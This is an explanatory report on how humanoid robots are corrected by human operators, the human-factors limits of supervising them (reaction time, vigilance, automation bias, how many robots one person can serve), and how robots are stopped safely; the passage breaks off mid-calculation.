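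$$\pi_{\text{exec}}(o_t) = g_t\,\pi_H(o_t) + (1-g_t)\,\pi_\theta(o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot senses, $\pi_H$ the human's choice of action and $\pi_\theta$ the policy's. Only moments with $g_t = 1$ enter the training data. This departs from the theory, because the expert no longer labels every situation the robot visits, and the bound of order $u\,\varepsilon\,T$ does not automatically carry over.

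The equipment determines how good the operator's actions are. In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) built a pair of small replica arms for the R1 Pro, a robot with two arms and a torso on a wheeled base. While the policy is in control, motors move the replicas along with its commands, so they are already in the right position when the operator reaches for them. Touching a grip gives her control of both arms, the torso, the base and the grippers at once. The parts cost about $1,260.

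### What a few rounds achieve

Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) collected the demonstrations for *Pixel-UMI* without a robot. People wore a headset and handled grippers like the robot's while they folded a cardboard box (393 demonstrations) or put a jacket on a hanger and hung it up (261). The recordings captured where the hands went but not how hard they pressed, and the first policies averaged only 6.82 percent task progress, a measure that gives partial credit for completed stages. An operator then corrected the robot through 60 successful runs of each task, and retraining raised progress to 50.68 percent. Another 60 runs of each task raised it to 79.77 percent. The evaluations used 20 trials from four randomised starting arrangements.

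Each round took the robot further into the task, so the next round's corrections dealt with later stages. Liu and colleagues therefore expect longer tasks to need more rounds.

Some of this gain could have come simply from having more data. Ai and colleagues tested this on eight tasks, two of them in simulation. They gave one policy 100 more demonstrations and a second policy 100 runs with corrections, collected in four rounds of 25. Before the extra data, the policies succeeded in 25.6 percent of attempts on average. The demonstrations raised this by 32.7 percentage points and the corrections by 68.3. The results for the four household tasks on the R1 Pro, out of 25 attempts each, were as follows.

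| Task | First policy | With 100 more demonstrations | With 100 corrected runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare breakfast bowls | 1 | 19 | 24 |
| Box up books | 3 | 13 | 23 |
| Make microwave popcorn | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Turn on a radio | 6 | 14 | 24 |

These differences are large and unlikely to be due to chance. The final success rates are less certain than they look, because even 25 successes out of 25 are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a robot that fails one time in nine.

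On two short simulated tasks, most of the benefit came from having corrections at all, and repeating the cycle added less. When Ai and colleagues collected all 100 corrected runs in one batch using the first policy, the success rate was 80.0 percent at taking a radio from a fridge and 89.2 percent at picking up strawberries, compared with 90.0 and 92.8 percent after four rounds.

Studies disagree about which parts of a corrected run to keep for training. When Ai and colleagues trained on everything, including the stretches where the policy was in control, success on the fridge task stayed close, at 88.0 percent, but success on the strawberry task fell to 10.8 percent. In Liu and colleagues' tests, training on whole runs gave 79.77 percent progress, compared with 69.77 percent for takeovers alone. One likely reason for the difference is that Liu and colleagues kept only runs that ended in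 success, so their autonomous stretches contained fewer bad examples.

### Leaving the original policy alone

Retraining a large policy is expensive and can damage what it already does well. *Residual correction* avoids this by freezing the original policy and training a small second network to adjust its output:

$$a = a_{\text{base}} + \Delta a$$

If the robot always holds the cup two degrees off vertical, the residual correction $\Delta a$ can fix the error. The method works less well when the right action is very different from the original one. In both of the simulated tasks that Ai and colleagues used, residual correction scored lower than the uncorrected policy after four rounds: 19.6 percent versus 39.6 percent on the fridge task, and 46.8 percent versus 53.2 percent on the strawberry task.

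*FlowDAgger* (Murray, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also freezes the policy but adjusts its input. Many recent policies start from random numbers, called noise, and refine them step by step into a movement. For a given camera image, the starting noise determines the movement. FlowDAgger works backwards from the operator's action to the noise that would have produced it, and trains a small network to choose such noise in similar situations.

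Murray and colleagues raised average success across twelve simulated tasks from 53 to 78 percent in this way, compared with 64 percent for residual correction. Residual correction did better on a door lock, where a small, consistent adjustment was enough. On real robot arms, ten runs with corrections raised success at packing a toolbox from 13 to 80 percent over 30 attempts. The frozen policy must already be able to produce something close to the right movement, so no choice of noise will make it level a cup if nothing in its training resembles that.

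### Judging the takeover as well as the robot

Every method so far treats the operator's actions as correct. On a humanoid with fingered hands, they often aren't.

*ROVE* (2026), by the robotics arm of the Chinese carmaker XPENG and three universities, tested takeovers on XPENG's IRON humanoid. A supervisor paused the robot when he saw a failure coming. An operator wearing motion-capture gear and a VR headset then matched the robot's pose as closely as possible and took control. Even skilled operators hesitated at first, pulled the hand back, or needed time to get used to the robot's posture, and they had no touch feedback.

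In both tasks that *ROVE* covers, plain HG-DAgger did worse on the IRON than the policy trained on demonstrations alone. The retrained robot often hesitated as its operators had. The same method took the R1 Pro above 90 percent, so the algorithm alone can't explain the failure. The R1 Pro has simple grippers, and its operators use replica arms that already match its pose, whereas the IRON's operators had to match the pose themselves and control 50 joint values, including those for the fingers.

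Reinforcement learning can be used to sort good takeovers from bad ones. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, described a version called RECAP in *π\*0.6* in November 2025. A second network, the *critic*, estimates how close the robot is to finishing its task. Engineers use these estimates to label each short stretch of movement as better or worse than usual, but they label the operator's corrections as good without checking them. They then train the policy on both kinds of movement with the labels attached, and ask it for the better kind when the robot is working. The company reported that RECAP more than doubled throughput on some of its hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate.

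*ROVE* extends the critic's judgement to the operator. Each step costs one point and a failure costs 500, so a situation 100 steps from success has a value of about −100. Suppose that 16 steps later the robot is 70 steps away. The *advantage* of that stretch is

$$-16 + (-70) - (-100) = +14$$

If the operator fumbles for 16 steps and is still 100 steps from finishing the task, the advantage is −16, even though a human was in control. The policy learns to favour stretches whose advantage is in the top 30 percent.

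A critic that learned from averages would rate a leaning cup by the typical recovery, clumsy ones included. The researchers therefore used a lopsided loss,

$$\left|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{\hat V < V\}\right|\,(\hat V - V)^2$$

in which $V$ is the critic's estimate and $\hat V$ the value that the recorded run suggests. With $\tau = 0.9$, for instance, a run that goes better than the estimate counts nine times as much as one that goes worse by the same amount. The estimate therefore moves towards what good operators achieved from that position.

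Over three rounds, the robot's success at erasing a whiteboard rose from 9 to 16 out of 20 attempts, and its success at putting bread in a toaster rose from 17 to 26 out of 30. *ROVE* had the best average of the methods compared, which included RECAP using the same robot data. With so few attempts, small gaps between methods could easily be chance, but the rise on both tasks is less likely to be. Neither task required walking, and the researchers list walking, including how to take over safely while the robot walks, as future work.

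### The jolt at handover

Part of the clumsiness comes from the handover itself. Suppose the robot is gripping a cup while the operator's hand is open. If the software immediately starts copying her hand, the robot opens its fingers and drops the cup before she has moved.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, removed this jolt by copying changes in her pose. In simplified form, the target for each fingertip is

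$$x_{\text{robot}}(t) = x_{\text{robot}}(t_0) + \left[x_{\text{human}}(t) - x_{\text{human}}(t_0)\right]$$

where $t_0$ is the moment of takeover. If she keeps still, the robot's grip stays as it was. On a pair of arms with 21-jointed hands, the method cut the sudden change in command by 99.8 percent when the robot was holding a bread clip. Switching directly to the operator's pose often made the robot drop its tool or release a drill's trigger.

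It also helped after the handover. When two operators picked up and placed small parts, they had one failed grasp in ten trials, compared with eight under ordinary teleoperation, and took an average of 42.8 seconds instead of 52.9. But they pulled the drill's trigger successfully in only eight of ten trials, compared with all ten under ordinary teleoperation. They sometimes needed a moment to adapt to the relative mapping.

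Better takeovers also produced better training data. Li and colleagues started with 20 hours of teleoperation and added another hour of either teleoperation or runs with corrections. Policies trained on the corrections scored 19 percent higher on average across three long tasks, with ten attempts per policy. The best results generally came from a "copilot" mode, in which the policy keeps controlling the robot and the operator only makes small adjustments. Full takeovers move the robot further from what it would have done by itself, so the recordings are less like the situations it later encounters.

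### Correcting before the error

An operator who waits for the robot to make a mistake before taking over records how to recover from it. The robot may then learn to make recovery movements even when nothing is wrong, such as putting down a steady cup to grasp it again.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, gave the operator a headset that draws the gripper's planned movement for the next 1.5 seconds in front of the robot arm. She can take over before the arm follows a bad plan. While she steers, the policy keeps producing plans that the robot doesn't carry out. The software pairs each plan she overrode with the movement the robot made under her control, and training makes the policy favour that movement over the plan.

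With five correction runs per condition, this raised average success to 70.3 percent, compared with 44.0 percent for HG-DAgger with ordinary corrections. For a larger pre-trained policy, the figures were 76.9 and 57.8 percent. This comparison changes both when the operator intervenes and how the policy learns from the intervention, so Jiang and colleagues tested every combination, including a mix of two early and three late correction runs. Each success rate below is an average over their four tasks, based on 100 attempts.

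| How the policy learned | Late corrections | Mixed | Early corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the operator | 37% | 52% | 40% |
| Preferring her movement to the rejected plan | 31% | 12% | 54% |

Early correction made little difference under plain imitation, and on towel folding it did slightly worse than late correction. Its advantage appeared only when the policy also learned from the rejected plans. Oddly, mixing was the best option for imitation and the worst for the other method on all four tasks. Each task had only one small set of recordings per column, so an unusual run could have shifted these figures considerably.

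Early correction cut the robot's unnecessary recovery movements to roughly a tenth. But a robot that people always correct in time collects few examples of recovering from mistakes, and drift is a problem because robots lack such examples. Mixed data worked well in imitation learning, which fits the idea that a robot needs both early corrections and examples of recovery.

### Does correction make itself unnecessary?

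If the robot learns from each takeover, takeovers should become rarer until nobody needs to watch. Su and colleagues expect takeovers to decline as the policy improves, and suggest using the frequency of takeovers to decide whether to collect more corrections.

Takeovers have so far declined over successive rounds. Between the first and fourth rounds in Ai and colleagues' study, takeovers per run fell by 63.4 percent and time under human control fell by 72.0 percent. *RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) let people correct a robot arm by drawing a path or a target point on its camera image, or by giving a rough direction. After two or three rounds, interventions fell from 2.86 to 1.60 per run with one policy across three tasks. On a bread-insertion task with three policies, they fell from 2.60 to 0.47.

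None of these figures is zero. A 63.4 percent drop over three rounds is about 28 percent per round. At that pace, it would take 14 rounds after the first to reach one hundredth of the original number. Real progress could well be slower, since the easy faults are fixed first. In the book-boxing task, takeovers for picking up books became much rarer, but a peak remained where the robot had to grip a basket by both handles. Results also differed between operators. When three people each corrected a robot hanging mugs over three rounds, the cumulative share of time under human control fell from 34.6 to 19.9 percent for one, but only from 16.4 to 14.7 percent for another. All the operators also had to keep watching between takeovers, and these measures don't include that time.

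#### New settings

Most of the evidence comes from the places where people made the corrections. Ai and colleagues varied the starting positions of the robot and some objects, but only within marked areas. Their result of 24 breakfasts out of 25 is therefore little evidence of how the robot would perform in a kitchen with deeper drawers or a different floor plan. Murray and colleagues state that corrections improve behaviour only in the kinds of situation where people give them. A care home that buys a well-corrected robot can expect the need for takeovers to rise again when the robot arrives, and after any large change to the home's rooms or routines.

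#### Older skills

Retraining a robot on one task can also erase its ability to do others. Murray and colleagues tested this in simulation by improving a policy's use of a hammer and then checking its performance on five tasks it had already mastered.

| Method | Success with the hammer | Average on the five older tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 40% | 96% |
| FlowDAgger | 84% | 88% |
| Residual correction | 56% | 69% |
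| Corrections through a small set of added weights | 68% | 30% |
| Full retraining on 50 new demonstrations | 80% | 2% |

Full retraining doubled success with the hammer, but the robot lost nearly all its other skills. Even FlowDAgger, which leaves the original policy unchanged, cut success at a pushing task from 96 to 56 percent. All four methods improved performance with the hammer, so testing only that would have missed these losses.

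The usual protection against forgetting is to mix old data into each round of training. Li and colleagues and Zou and colleagues do this, and Jiang and colleagues keep the original demonstrations in training to limit forgetting. Mixing protects only the skills the old data covers, and a buyer who fine-tunes a licensed policy may not have that data. For a robot with dozens of duties, the safe course is to retest all of them after every round, which could easily cost more than collecting the corrections.

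#### Errors that nobody notices

An operator corrects only what she sees and considers wrong. If the robot regularly puts tea down too close to the edge of the table but no cup falls, she may never step in. Under strict HG-DAgger, the habit stays. Methods that also train on successful autonomous runs, such as FlowDAgger, can reinforce it, because those deliveries count as good examples. Murray and colleagues also warn that consistent biases in the operator's corrections may show up in the adapted policy.

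This also makes the number of takeovers an unreliable measure of progress. Suppose a robot makes 50 errors in 100 deliveries and the operator catches 90 percent of them, so she takes over 45 times. After retraining, the robot makes 40 errors in another 100 deliveries, but the operator trusts it more and catches only half, so she takes over 20 times. Takeovers have fallen by more than half, but errors have fallen by only a fifth, and uncorrected errors have risen from 5 to 20. To measure progress, the maker needs an error count that doesn't depend on the operator, for example from a second person who reviews a random sample of the deliveries in which she never intervened.

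## Whether a person can supervise autonomous humanoids in time

An operator may trust her robot too much, and she may also have very little time to catch its errors. Under supervised autonomy, she watches a screen while the robot carries the tea from the counter to the armchair. If the cup starts to tilt, she has to notice, understand what is happening, decide what to do and act before the tea spills.

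### From a tilting cup to a pressed button

Psychologists have timed each of these steps, mostly in laboratories and driving studies.

| Step | What researchers timed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Pressing a key when an expected light comes on | 0.2 to 0.25 s |
| Understanding | Grasping an unfamiliar traffic scene | 7 to 12 s for the positions of the cars, 20 s or more for their relative speeds |
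| Deciding | Choosing the key that matches one of several lamps | About 0.15 s more each time the number of lamps doubles |
| Acting | Moving a stylus to a target | 0.18 to 0.73 s, depending on distance and target size |

The figures for deciding and acting come from experiments by William Hick (1952) and Paul Fitts (1954). The figure for understanding comes from Zhenji Lu and colleagues (2017), who showed 34 people traffic clips lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the cars on a map. Longer clips made the maps more accurate, up to about 7 to 12 seconds.

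Adding up the rows would give a misleading total, because a supervisor who has followed the whole delivery understands the situation much faster than one who has just looked up. Braking studies are a better guide for the attentive supervisor. Marc Green reviewed them in 2000 and estimated that drivers brake in 0.7 to 0.75 seconds when they know exactly what is coming, in about 1.25 seconds when the car ahead brakes, and in about 1.5 seconds when something unexpectedly enters their path. These times include moving the foot to the pedal. So 1.5 seconds is a fair estimate for a supervisor who is watching one robot, is surprised by what it does and only has to press stop.

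People take longer to react when they are not already in control. A 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies of automated cars found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over, and many of them were responding to an alarm. Steering a humanoid out of trouble takes longer than stopping it, especially if the operator must first match its pose, as XPENG's operators had to.

### How far the robot gets in the meantime

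While a supervisor reacts, a moving robot travels a distance equal to its speed multiplied by the reaction time. If the supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to react, a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 1.5 m. At 0.5 metres per second, the maximum that China's new standards recommend near people, it travels 0.75 m. 1X's *NEO Home Robot* lists a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second for the home humanoid NEO, which gives 2.1 m, or most of the width of a small kitchen. The robot then needs more distance to stop.

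A remote supervisor also sees the robot late, and her commands reach it late:

$$d = v\,(t_{\text{video}} + t_{\text{person}} + t_{\text{command}})$$

In *HuMiT*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured part of this delay on a Unitree G1 humanoid. They filmed an operator and the robot together at 200 frames per second and timed how long the robot took to repeat her punches, squats and waves. The median delay over 16 matched movements was 65 milliseconds and the mean was 83. Three other systems, measured the same way, took between 120 and 245 milliseconds. The slowest waits for a fifth of a second of the operator's motion before copying it.

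The operator and robot in this test shared a room and a Wi-Fi network. An operator supervising a home robot remotely would need an internet connection and video from the robot. If the video takes 0.2 seconds to reach her and the connection adds 0.1 seconds to her command (both assumed figures), the total delay is about 1.87 seconds, including 1.5 seconds for her reaction and 0.065 for the robot's. In that time the robot covers 1.87 m at 1 metre per second, or 0.93 m at half that speed.

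The person accounts for most of that time, so a faster network would hardly shorten it. Delay matters more once she is steering, because she waits to see the result of each movement before making the next. In Cao and colleagues' test, the G1 caught a thrown ball in two of ten attempts and two slower systems never caught it, but that difference could be luck. Everyday tasks such as carrying a water jug gave stronger evidence, because operators of the slower systems had to pause and correct after each motion.

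A robot hand moving at half a metre per second hits a resident half a metre away in one second, before a surprised supervisor can press anything. Only limits set in advance, such as a cap on speed or grip force, help in that case. A supervisor is useful for trouble that develops over several seconds or longer, such as a robot heading for the wrong room or a cup left near the edge of a table.

### Why attention fails

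This section has so far assumed that the supervisor is alert. During the Second World War, British radar operators on patrol aircraft seemed to miss more submarines the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth tested this with a blank clock dial whose pointer moved one step every second and occasionally jumped two. People watched it for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump. There were twelve double jumps in each half hour, and people missed about 16 percent of them in the first half hour, 26 percent in the second and 28 percent in the fourth. Psychologists call this decline in detection the *vigilance decrement*.

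Most of the loss came early, which is a problem for eight-hour shifts spent supervising a robot. A humanoid in a care home is more interesting to watch than a clock hand, so the decline might be slower. But its errors may be much rarer than one every two and a half minutes, and people miss more of what they are looking for when it rarely appears. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search cluttered images for a tool. When half the images contained one, people missed 7 percent of the tools, and when only one image in a hundred did, they missed 30 percent. Improving the robot's policy makes its errors rarer, and therefore makes the remaining ones harder to spot.

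A computer that raises alerts can help, but it can also lead to automation bias, or relying too much on the machine. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task. All had gauges they knew to be accurate, and some also had a computer that flagged events and recommended responses. In six events that the computer failed to flag, students without it responded correctly 97 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for students with it. When the computer recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

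A humanoid's appearance may make this worse. Liu and colleagues note that people credit human-like robots with understanding and social competence they may not have. A supervisor who sees the robot turn its head towards the cup could easily assume it has noticed the tilt.

The remaining problem is a loss of *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) had people choose driving routes with varying amounts of help from an expert system, then made the system fail. People who had left the choice entirely to the system understood less of the situation and took longer to decide after it failed. In a driving simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers who took back control from an automated car needed 35 to 40 seconds before their steering was stable again. They had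 their hands on the wheel long before that, so the first touch of the controls is too early to count a takeover as complete.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display for supervising a software agent that browses the web to answer questions. The display listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Twelve people found errors faster with it than with the ordinary log of steps, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18 standard deviations). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than they were with the ordinary log (0.85 standard deviations). Participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

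A study of twelve people checking web searches is weak evidence about robots. But a supervisor who reads a list of the robot's steps on a screen could make the same mistake, because a robot can follow a reasonable plan and still spill something.

### The hardest part with the least practice

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied process control, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why these problems tend to occur together. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which is largely watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People are poor at watching for long periods. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use, and up-to-date knowledge of the process, which operators get mainly by running it. The failures left to them are also the unusual, difficult ones, because the machine handles the ordinary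 cases.

Bainbridge concluded, contrary to most business plans, that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest spending on operator training.

In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the argument to software agents and claim that overseeing them wears down the abilities oversight requires. Much of the research they draw on concerns people writing or coding with AI. They propose that employers rotate staff, train them to recognise fatigue, and preserve their skill at the underlying task. These remedies would also suit the oversight of robots.

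Humanoid companies can keep their supervisors in practice more easily than a chemical plant could in 1983, because they already need people to drive robots to produce training data. An operator could teleoperate in the morning and supervise in the afternoon. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift. This maintains manual skill, but it gives little practice with rare failures, such as a tilting cup, unless somebody stages them.

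### How many robots can one person serve?

If each robot needs its own supervisor, the owner might as well hire a person to carry the tea. The usual estimate of how many one person can handle comes from Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who proposed a measure called *fan-out* in 2003. *Neglect time* is how long a robot works acceptably without help, and *interaction time* is how long a person needs to get it going again. Then

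$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

If each robot works for 20 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, one supervisor can handle 20/2 + 1 = 11 robots. While she helps one, the other ten work, and by the time she has helped those ten, the first needs her again.

This schedule works only if the robots need help one at a time. In practice, two cups may tilt in the same minute, and then nothing may happen for half an hour. Suppose instead that each robot needs help at random, after 20 minutes of work on average, and that the help takes a random amount of time, averaging 2 minutes. Standard queueing theory then gives the following results for one supervisor.

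| Robots | Share of her time spent helping | Requests that find her busy | Average wait before help starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 18% | 24 s |
| 5 | 44% | 35% | 56 s |
| 8 | 66% | 59% | 2 min 11 s |
| 11 | 84% | 79% | 4 min 17 s |

With 11 robots, the supervisor is already busy when nearly four in five requests arrive, although she is idle 16 percent of the time. How many robots one person can supervise depends on how long each robot can wait. A robot standing still with an empty tray may be able to wait four minutes, but one holding a resident by the arm can't wait at all. If the home wants an average wait of less than a minute, one person can serve about five robots.

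The table also leaves out the time she needs to work out what each robot was doing. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2008) simulated one person controlling several drones, and found that including waiting times cut the predicted number of drones the person could handle by up to 67 percent. Loss of situation awareness was the largest cause. Even when the drones were highly automated and needed the operator only for exceptions, it cut the number by 36 percent.

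Both calculations assume that somebody or something tells the supervisor which robot needs her. If she has to find trouble herself by checking five screens in turn for ten seconds each, every robot goes unwatched for 40 seconds at a time. So supervising several robots safely depends on reliable automatic calls for help.

### What driverless cars have taught

Driverless taxis are the best-documented case of one person helping many machines. In 2023 Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, told CNBC that its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time. It had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and the assistants answered 98 percent of requests within three seconds.

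Fan-out is the inverse of the share of time a machine needs help, so cars that need help 2 to 4 percent of the time imply a fan-out of 25 to 50 cars per person. Cruise assigned far fewer cars to each person, as the queueing results suggest it should. Its assistants also answered calls from the whole fleet as a team, so one could take a call when another was busy. A care home with one supervisor for its own robots has no one to do this, which is a good reason for several homes to share a team.

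Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, told US Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars each. The assistants answer questions from the car, such as whether a lane is closed, while the car's own software keeps driving. Most of the time budget worked out above doesn't apply to them, because the car makes decisions needed within seconds, such as when to brake, and the assistants handle those that can wait.

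Self-driving cars sometimes make quick decisions badly. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car then started to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres in a few seconds, at a little over 3 metres per second. A remote assistant who opened the video at that moment would barely have had time to work out where the pedestrian was.

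Requests can also arrive together. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent requests for confirmation before crossing junctions. Waymo said the spike in requests delayed its answers and added to the congestion. Humanoids could cause a similar spike if a faulty new policy were installed in many homes on the same night.

Humanoids are probably harder to supervise than the comparison suggests. Streets have lanes, signs and detailed maps, so a remote assistant can understand a scene fairly quickly. It would be harder to tell from a picture of a stranger's kitchen whether a bowl of grey liquid is soup or washing-up water.

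### Crew chiefs in warehouses

Remote helpers have worked with warehouse robot arms for years. Plus One Robotics sells vision software and robot cells for handling parcels, and Robotics & Automation News (2025) lists FedEx, DHL and Geodis among the company's users. Its remote supervisors, called crew chiefs, can step in at any hour when an arm needs help, according to Robotics 24/7's *how supervised autonomy keeps robot arms moving*.

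The conditions are about as favourable to human supervision as they get. The arm is bolted down, so it can wait safely for an answer. A wrong answer usually means a dropped parcel, and warehouses look much alike to the person watching the screen. Few of these advantages apply to a walking humanoid near frail people.

The Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) describes a factory robot that is closer to a humanoid. The robot, AIR, has light, tendon-driven arms and a wheeled base. An operator controls it from its first shift, and its software learns from the recordings until it can do the task alone, which the company says typically happens within a month. The operator then stays available for situations that are new to the robot. The company is still testing AIR with manufacturers.

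### A stranger in the kitchen

Home robots bring remote operators into private rooms. The most prominent example is NEO, a humanoid from the American company 1X that is 168 cm tall and weighs 30 kg. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced it in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month, with American deliveries starting in 2026. In May 2026, 1X planned to reach its first private customers by the end of the year, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. The company was still taking pre-orders that October, and Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* treats the delivery dates as plans, not as evidence of widespread use. 1X employees have been testing NEO at home, and 1X's *NEO Factory* describes plans to put more NEOs into that programme.

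NEO works autonomously by default. For a chore it doesn't know, the owner can schedule a session with a "1X Expert", an employee in the United States who guides the robot remotely while it records what to learn. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that the expert wears a VR headset and sees through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head. The owner must approve the expert's access each time, by voice or phone, and the lights around the robot's ears change colour during the session. In an early press test under human control, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing. It nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

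Expert Mode is therefore scheduled teleoperation. It helps with chores the owner knows are difficult, but an expert booked for Thursday's laundry won't see the robot drop a glass on Tuesday. 1X says owners can monitor NEO through an app, but it also invites them to leave a list of chores and come home to a cleaner house. An owner who does that leaves the robot unsupervised unless she keeps checking her phone. According to SMARTmania, 1X blocks cooking at first, which protects people from the worst accidents without anyone having to watch.

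The subscription price helps explain why nobody watches all the time. If a supervisor cost $20 an hour (an invented figure), the whole $499 monthly fee would buy about 25 hours a month, less than an hour a day. Sharing the supervisor among five homes would raise that to about four hours a day, but would still leave nothing to pay for the robot.

Continuous watching would also reduce privacy. An expert sees the rooms from roughly an adult's eye height. 1X promises to blur people in the picture and lets owners mark rooms that the robot may not enter. SMARTmania points out that blurring a face leaves the letters on the table readable, and that a robot barred from the bathroom can't clean it. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* reports fears that someone could use a remotely controlled robot to ransack the house. The article also quotes 1X's assurances that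 it doesn't sell the data or build profiles from it, and that owners can opt out of contributing to training.

These protections make correction somewhat harder. An operator steering a robot's hand past a blurred child can't see where the child is looking. If an owner opts out of sharing recordings, a fault that appears only in her kitchen may go unfixed. Sessions by appointment seem a reasonable compromise for laundry. The choice is harder for someone who needs help getting out of a chair, because she has the most to gain from a watchful operator but would also spend the most time on camera.

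### A permanent job or a passing stage?

Erik Nieves, who runs Plus One Robotics, sees supervision as a lasting business. In his company's *The Missing Middle*, he compares two models that already succeed. A conventional factory robot multiplies one worker's output but can do only what it was programmed to do. A surgical robot is flexible but needs a dedicated surgeon. Nieves places supervised autonomy between them, in which one crew chief looks after many robots and supplies the flexibility they lack.

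He sells such systems, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument has merit regardless of who makes it. New kinds of parcels, rooms and residents keep appearing, and a person who can deal with a strange case in two minutes may be cheaper than months of training a policy for it. The arrangement also works with an imperfect robot, as long as it can work for a while and wait when it gets stuck.

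Other companies describe human help as temporary. 1X says that NEO is "built for full autonomy" and has since announced that the robot is starting to learn on its own. Figure published the best numbers for this view in September 2026. Its robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes that were new to their policy. They completed 56 percent of the trials, compared with 9 percent for a policy without pre-training on the company's recordings of human behaviour. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that they could recover from mistakes without direct human intervention. These are Figure's own results, which outside researchers have not reviewed.

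The success rate rose steeply, from 9 to 56 percent, and if it keeps rising, people will step in far less often. But at 56 percent the robot still fails in nearly half its attempts, and its success rate at making beds is little guide to how much harm its failures cause. The robot needs a supervisor because it could fall on someone, not because it could leave a bed unmade.

The two positions are largely about different jobs, so they conflict less than they seem to. Better policies can end the job of watching a robot all day, which people are bad at anyway. But better policies also make the job of answering rare calls harder to eliminate and harder to do. If a robot needs two minutes of help every 200 hours, the fan-out formula assigns 6,001 such robots to one person. She would spend all day answering calls from buildings she had never seen, each about a problem that a very good policy could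 not solve. She would need seven to twelve seconds just to see where everything is, so she would respond too late to anything that was moving.

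## Stopping a robot that falls when its power is cut

A supervisor who takes a second and a half to react is too slow for anything that moves quickly, so a humanoid also needs equipment that stops it automatically, and a safe way to stop. A factory arm can halt almost anywhere on its path, but a humanoid carrying tea may have one foot in the air when the stop signal arrives, and could fall.

Engineers distinguish stops by what triggers them. A person triggers an *emergency stop* with a single action, usually hitting a red button, and it overrides everything else the machine is doing. A *protective stop* is usually automatic. When a sensor detects somebody too close, the machine halts in an orderly way so that it can resume once the person has gone. Either stop should leave the robot in a safe state.

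### What happens to the power

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the motors' power.

| Category | Power to the motors | Bolted arm | Standing humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once | Brakes clamp the joints and the arm stays put | Falls |
| 1 | Stays on until the machine has stopped, then goes off | Slows smoothly, then the brakes hold it | Falls when the power goes off, unless it has already sat or knelt |
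| 2 | Stays on | Holds its position | Keeps balancing, if its balance controller works |

The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, because a faulty machine that still has power could start moving again.

A typical factory arm has spring-loaded brakes that close when it loses power, so cutting the power is a simple and reliable way to make it safe. Brakes in a humanoid's legs would help less, because they would lock the robot in whatever pose it had reached, and a robot locked in mid-stride falls over.

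Category 1 is therefore the natural choice for a legged robot's emergency stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes a stop in which the motors keep their power until the robot can stop gently without falling over. The robot's posture at that point still matters, because a robot that halts upright will fall a moment after it loses power.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes this problem in Digit, the company's two-legged warehouse robot. The third generation at first had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, which created a new hazard because Digit fell if communication between the two failed. The company later moved the controller on board and gave Digit a category 1 stop, which also operates when the robot loses communication.

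### How fast and how hard it falls

The simplest model of a falling humanoid is an inverted pendulum, with all its mass at one point on top of a stiff, weightless rod that pivots at the ankles. If $\theta$ is the lean from vertical, $h$ the height of the centre of mass and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, then

$$\ddot\theta = \frac{g}{h}\sin\theta$$

The further the robot leans, the faster the lean grows. For a robot that starts at rest with a small lean $\theta_0$, the solution is approximately

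$$\theta(t) = \theta_0\cosh\!\left(\frac{t}{\sqrt{h/g}}\right)$$

With the centre of mass at 0.9 m, $\sqrt{h/g}$ is about 0.30 seconds. Going from a 5° lean to a 30° lean then takes

$$t = 0.303 \times \operatorname{arcosh}(30/5) \approx 0.75 \text{ s}$$

The whole fall takes 1.1 seconds, so the robot is on the ground before a surprised supervisor has pressed anything. The last 60° take only about 0.35 seconds. If the robot's body is already moving forwards at half a metre per second when the power is cut, it tips to 30° from upright in about 0.43 seconds.

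Now suppose the robot weighs 60 kg and its centre of mass drops 0.7 m, from 0.9 m to 0.2 m. The fall releases

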